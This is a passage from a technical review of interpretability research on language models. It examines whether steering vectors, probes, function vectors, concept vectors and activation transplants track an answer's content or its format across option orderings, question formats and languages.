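*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration on the answer format in unsteered models. The study gave Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B descriptions of 60 cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models answered either in their own words or by choosing from four lettered options.

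A probe could predict from the case description whether a patient might need emergency care, but this was harder at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing.

| Model | Case description | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 0.525 |

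The scores for the case description were almost identical in the free-text format, but this is expected because the description comes before the options, and later text can't change the model's states there. The decline at the last token is more informative, although it was not statistically significant in the 4B model.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to split the last token's state into features and calculated how much each feature would directly raise or lower the scores of the four answer letters. Features that were most active in the answer instructions or the option list accounted for 93.2% of the total effect in Gemma 3 4B and 91.9% in the 12B model. The three features they had identified as medical were inactive at this token in every case.

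These percentages come from a direct calculation that leaves out the later layers, so they are not causal effects. Where a feature is most active also doesn't establish what the feature encodes. For example, the option list contains the text "See a doctor in 24–48 hours", and a feature that tracks this recommendation could well be most active there.

The models' answers followed content. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues assigned the letters in all 23 other ways, the models kept the same recommendation in 64.5% (4B), 80.3% (12B) and 82.6% (Qwen) of cases. They kept the same letter in only 21–23%, about the rate expected by chance. A final state full of answer-format features is therefore compatible with an earlier choice based on content.

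The researchers tried to steer the 4B model away from the format by subtracting the average difference between the two formats from layer 29, at up to four times its normal strength. Only two of 60 answers changed.

### Other methods and other tasks

On NormBank, the symbol effect also exceeded the content effect when Gao and colleagues used *inference-time intervention*, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads rather than to the residual stream. Under the five new mappings, the symbol effect ranged from 6.26 to 7.34 and the content effect from −3.05 to 1.71. These figures exclude Llama, where the method produced no gain even under the original mapping.

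On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the symbol effect was again larger than the content effect under all five new mappings when averaged over models. The symbol effect exceeded the content effect by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama. In Qwen, the content effect was larger by 1.97, and it was the larger effect under all five mappings.

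Skill at the task could explain this for Qwen and Mistral, but not for Gemma. Without steering, Qwen's accuracy was generally the highest (61–83%) and Mistral's was barely above chance (36–45%). Gemma answered 64–67% correctly, yet it favoured the symbols most strongly. When Gemma is excluded, the average favours symbols under only three of the five mappings.

On Social Chemistry 101, a set of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the content effect was larger than the symbol effect, the reverse of the earlier ordering. This held under all five new mappings when averaged over the four models, with a positive content effect each time (0.07 to 0.20 on a probability scale). At most two models favoured the symbols under any one mapping.

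Differences in setup, rather than the task, may explain this reversal. Gao and colleagues used layer 16 in Llama and Mistral and layer 20 in Gemma, compared with 23 and 31 in the main NormBank test. Those earlier layers are about halfway through the networks, where the NormBank vectors also leaned towards content. The pairs, steering strength and prompt also differed. Running both datasets at the same layers would show how much of the difference is due to the task.

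### Averaging the vector over all mappings

If a steering vector favours C because its target was always labelled C, the obvious fix is to vary the labels while building the vector. The letter terms then cancel, as they do when averaging over both orders of two options, and the difference between expected and taboo remains.

Gao and colleagues built such vectors, rescaled them to the length of the originals and repeated the test with 108 conditions. The table shows the symbol effect minus the content effect, so a negative number means the vector's content effect is larger.

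| Model | Original vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

Averaging the vectors helped in every model, though Mistral still slightly favoured the symbols. It also reduced the gain under the original mapping from 4.62 to 1.26. When the models answered with the label itself, such as "expected", the averaged vector worked better than the original (3.91 against 2.85). A researcher who compared only the gains under the original mapping would therefore have chosen the original vector.

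This test included new symbols and row orders, but it reused the six mappings that built the vector. A stricter test could build the vector from only the three mappings that rotate the labels, since the letter terms also cancel over those, and then try it on the three mappings in which two labels swap letters. Testing the vector on other labels, such as "forbidden" and "encouraged", would show whether it depends on the particular words.

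### What a content-following vector changes

Even a vector that favours "expected" under every mapping might only add a bias towards that answer. Gao and colleagues checked whether steering also made the models better at telling contexts apart, for example by favouring "expected" more strongly for the chef than for the engineer, and found that it did not. Compared with random vectors, the original vectors changed the accuracy of these comparisons by between −1.5 and −0.2 percentage points, depending on the answer format, and the averaged vectors by between −0.7 and −0.3. They added the same vector in both contexts, so the vector itself could not adjust to the difference between them.

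A vector might also amplify whichever answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* tested this in Gemma-3-4B with a fixed vector, the average difference between the model's states after correct and incorrect answers. On both a social bias test and a safety knowledge test, the vector gave more help to whichever answer the model had initially considered more probable, even when that answer was wrong.

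A steering vector might only amplify whichever answer the model already prefers. Reordering the options would not reveal this if the model kept preferring the same content, so the experimenter would need to report results separately for questions where the model initially favours the target and those where it favours the alternative.

A steering vector's success on multiple-choice questions also does not predict its effect on what a model writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models scored the written answers from 0 to 10, and their scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The first column of numbers below gives the change in log-probability between the two options, and the second the change in the judges' score.

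| Behaviour and model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |

Only the changes in written answers for hallucination in the 13B model and sycophancy in the 7B model are clearly different from zero. The refusal vectors raised the probability of choosing an answer that refuses, whichever letter it had, but did not make the models refuse more often in their own words. A preference for one letter can't explain this failure, because the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94–110% of their multiple-choice effect when the two letters were swapped.

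### Adding a vector and transplanting a state

An experimenter can add a steering vector to a prompt that has no options at all, and so can test the same intervention on letters, label words and free text. The experimenter can also vary its strength or reverse its sign. Because the vector is an average over many scenarios, it leaves out most of what is particular to one donor, including the facts of its question.

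The averaging also removes anything that varies between prompts, even if the model relies on it. For example, a model might store only a pointer to the row of its chosen option, not the option's content. If the target appears in every row equally often, the pointers cancel and the averaged vector has no effect. An activation copied from a single run would still contain that run's pointer. When an averaged vector fails, that is evidence against a shared content direction, but the model may still be using a pointer.

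Adding a steering vector leaves the recipient's original state in place, and that state can outweigh the vector even when the vector does encode the answer's content. A stronger vector might overcome this, but it can also push the state outside the range the model normally produces. A whole-vector transplant avoids both problems by replacing the state with one from an actual run.

Adding a vector can also succeed along a direction that the model seldom uses. The vector built from letter sensitivities measures how strongly later layers respond to a change, whether or not ordinary runs differ in that way. An experimenter can check this by applying the one-dimensional swap from the tests of learned subspaces along the direction of a mapping-averaged vector. If the donor and recipient chose different contents but hardly differ along that direction, the swap will change almost nothing, even if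 adding the vector had a large effect.

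## Representations shared across question formats and languages

Researchers have also made much larger changes to a prompt than reordering its options, such as asking the same question without options or in another language. A representation that keeps its meaning through these changes may not keep it when the options are reordered, depending on what it represents. Most of this research concerns relations, such as "opposite of", rather than the individual answers a model chooses.

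### Function vectors

If a prompt lists "hot: cold, big: small" and ends with "clean:", a language model will usually continue with "dirty". It has to infer from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring this information to the last token. They averaged each head's output there over many such prompts. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The *causal indirect effect* of the head is

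CIE = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. (They counted only the questions that the model could answer when it had ten proper examples.)

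Function vectors also work when the wording changes. Across 20 other prompt templates, adding the vector raised average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that function vectors from written instructions and from examples rely on different, partly overlapping parts of the model. This contrasts with the view, which many researchers adopted because of results like those from the 20 templates, that function vectors encode the concept itself.

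### Concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when the question becomes multiple choice. They used Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) with seven concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each concept appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice, with 50 prompts for each combination. In a multiple-choice antonym prompt, for example, the model must pick the opposite of "unveil" from "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and print its letter.

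They also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept but not the format, using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a technique from neuroscience. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output at the last token for all 1,050 prompts.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of outputs.
3. Make a second table, with 1 for each pair that shares a concept, whatever the formats, and 0 for every other pair.
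4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two tables.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), an attention head scores highly if its outputs are more similar for prompts with the same concept than for prompts with different concepts. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. RSA involves no intervention, and *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) points out that a high score does not prove that a head is invariant to format or that the model uses its output.

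In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by question type, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a type. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular if one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple choice. The multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the model had to answer them with words instead of letters, so the difference in answer format does not fully explain the separation. The concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although those from prompts of the same question type had an average similarity of 0.55.

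The two methods also ranked different heads highest. In all four models, the top five heads for causal effect and the top five for RSA did not overlap. The two top-20 lists shared at most four heads.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, had already found this split in the two Llama models, using antonyms, categories and translation. Concept vectors from three heads had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. These vectors sometimes encoded the right concept even when the model answered wrongly. But the researchers found no such shared representation for "previous" and "next". The vectors for those prompts grouped by familiar lists, such as weekdays, or by whether the prompt used words or letters.

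### What nearly perpendicular vectors can share

Low cosine similarity does not rule out a shared code, because it compares whole vectors. Suppose a head's output is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, and that all the different parts are perpendicular:

antonym, open-ended = 3·f₁ + a

antonym, multiple choice = 3·f₂ + a

synonym, multiple choice = 3·f₂ + b

Each vector has a squared length of 10. The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.1, so they are almost perpendicular even though their concept part is identical. The two multiple-choice vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 despite their different concepts. These figures resemble the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, but a head with no shared concept part could produce nearly the same pattern, with a similarity of 0 instead of 0.1 between the antonym vectors.

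Opiełka and colleagues considered this objection and separated three heads that were important in all three formats from six that were important only in multiple choice. The common heads distinguished the concepts within multiple choice, but their outputs for the same concept were still nearly perpendicular across formats. They argue that if models represent concepts linearly, a shared concept should occupy a consistent subspace that cosine similarity can detect. This doesn't follow because, as the example shows, a large format part can keep cosine similarity low even when a single head's outputs share a concept part.

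A better test would first subtract the average vector for each format. In the example, this removes the format parts and makes the two antonym vectors identical. An experimenter could also do the same subtraction, then train a probe on open-ended prompts and test it on multiple-choice prompts. RSA, as Opiełka and colleagues applied it, can also miss such a head. The head in the example would get a low score because its vectors are more similar for prompts that share a format than for prompts that share a concept.

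Opiełka and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by taking attention head outputs from intact prompts in one format and inserting them into prompts with disrupted examples in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.23 when its output was moved from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended English prompts. In the reverse direction, the largest effect was only 0.02. The top five heads in each direction included two or three of the usual function-vector heads, but no concept-vector heads.

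Function-vector heads therefore carry something from multiple-choice prompts that also works in an open-ended run, even though their outputs differ greatly between the two formats. The outputs may share a component that represents the concept, or later layers may respond in the same way to two unrelated directions. Subtracting each format's average output and transplanting only the concept component would help distinguish these explanations.

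### Strong effects and stable effects

Opiełka and colleagues then steered the models with both kinds of vector. Their prompts gave three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two English–French translations and a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate the new word. The vector was meant to make them apply the earlier concept instead. The table shows the token whose probability rose most in Llama 3.1 70B when the new word was "salty" and the vector came from antonym prompts.

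| Format of the prompts behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The bracket is the token before the letter in the multiple-choice prompts, so that function vector promoted the format of the answer. This example favours the concept vectors, because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the steering strength that would maximise the average effect over all formats. Still, the pattern was similar for other concepts. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. Averaging a steering vector over answer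 mappings, as in the previous section, involves a similar trade-off.

The language of the answer also depended on the prompt rather than the concept vector. When the examples in the prompt were in Spanish, a concept vector from English antonym prompts steered Llama 3.1 70B towards the Spanish antonym. But concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can also introduce a new one.

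### Steering without a readable answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the *logit lens*, the same vocabulary projection used in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. The logit lens shows which tokens already score highest in a middle-layer state and, unlike a probe, requires no training.

Nadaf's study covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a function vector from each template by taking the average residual-stream state on prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them, rather than by summing attention-head outputs. Each vector was then tested on the other seven templates, giving 56 pairs per task and model and 4,032 in total.

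Steering vectors usually still worked on templates other than their own. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors reached 73.8% accuracy on their own template and 74.4% on the others, while English–Spanish vectors dropped from 83.3% to 65.6%. The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer. Once Nadaf accounted for the task, similarity explained at most 1.1% more of the variation. These results don't conflict with the multiple-choice results, because all the templates were open-ended questions in English.

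Nadaf counted a task as readable if the right token was among the logit lens's top ten predictions in more than 10% of examples at some layer, and as steerable if steering accuracy was above 10%.

| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 58 | 3 |
| Not readable | 10 | 1 |

In ten cases, steering worked but the logit lens could not read the answer. One was naming capitals in the base Llama model, where steering reached 88.0% but the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, including three that involved the colours of objects, the probe found nothing beyond what a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang could explain.

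Nadaf applied the logit lens to runs without steering or worked examples, which makes this comparison less surprising. After the last layer, the lens gives the model's own ranking of next tokens. A low score there means that the model was not about to output the capital, so the earlier layers may have contained no answer to read.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered runs. For capitals in the base Llama model, it still recovered the right token in at most 7.8% of examples. But the lens measure counts only the first token of the answer, whereas steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens. A model that writes "the city of Paris" would count as a steering success but could fail the lens test. Scoring both on the same token would show how much of the gap between them remains.

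Projecting the function vectors onto the vocabulary gave mostly meaningless fragments, even when steering accuracy was above 90%. Todd and colleagues, who built their vectors from head outputs, found more sensible words for most tasks, such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" for capitals. Both kinds of function vector can only represent the task or the kind of answer required, not the answer to a particular question, because the same vector has to produce Paris for France and Rome for Italy.

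### Moving a concept between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, transplanted particular concepts instead of tasks. Their prompts gave five example translations and then a word to translate. In one pair, the donor asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the recipient asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Copying the donor's state into the recipient could have four results:

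| | Recipient's concept | Donor's concept |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's output language | "lemon" in Chinese | "book" in Chinese |
| Donor's output language | "limone" | "libro" |

The researchers used 200 pairs of prompts and copied the last token's vector from one prompt (the donor) into the other at each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still mostly gave the second prompt's own answer, the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16 it switched to "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and from layer 17 onwards to the donor's answer, "libro" (Italian for "book"). The output language therefore reached the last token before the concept did. The Chinese word for "book" never became the main answer, because the vector already carried the donor's output language by the time it carried the donor's concept.

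To move the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues replaced the vector at the end of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later layers. When the chosen layer was anywhere from 0 to 15, the recipient gave the donor's concept in its own output language with very high probability.

This result could mean that the vector represents the concept of a book in a form common to all languages, or that it represents the German word "Buch", which the model then translates into Chinese. To distinguish these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept over five prompts with different pairs of languages. Averaging made the right answer more probable, whereas it should have become less probable if each vector were tied to its language, because the average would then be a confusing mixture. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not have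 this effect. The gain from mixing languages also appeared in five other models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the five input languages was Chinese, which was also the recipient's output language, so the Chinese word itself may have contributed to the gain. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by taking vectors from prompts that used no English, averaging them, and inserting them into prompts that asked for a definition in English. The definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those the model wrote from ordinary prompts, or closer.

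These results are good evidence that later layers can use a concept's representation without depending on the language it came from. The vectors may still differ across languages, because averaging them preserves whatever they share, even if each also has a large language-specific part. The concepts tested were also simple, mostly things that one could draw.

### From languages to option order

These translation results do not show that a model also carries a content code for its chosen option. The model learned the connection between "book" and its Chinese translation in training and can use it in every prompt, whereas the connection between "green" and the letter B exists only in the current list of options, where the model has to look it up. The transplanted concept was also a word that the prompt supplied. Its counterpart in multiple choice is the vector at the end of the option "green",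 which can represent green whether or not the model chooses it.

The function and concept vectors are less relevant to reordering, because they represent a relation such as "antonym". In multiple choice, that relation is part of what the question asks for, not the answer. Opiełka and colleagues placed the right answer at random among the four options, so a concept vector that identifies antonym prompts does so wherever the answer appears. But reordering the options doesn't change the relation, so this isn't evidence that the model has a representation of the chosen option.

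A representation shared across languages can still be specific to particular answers. In *Test, then Route*, the subspace for "dog" and "cat" worked across languages but failed when the answers became "fox" and "owl".

Failure across question formats also doesn't imply failure across option orderings. A model might use one set of directions to represent answers in multiple choice and another for open-ended answers. Transplanting a representation between formats would then fail, but the multiple-choice representation of "green" could still lead to the right letter under every ordering of the options.
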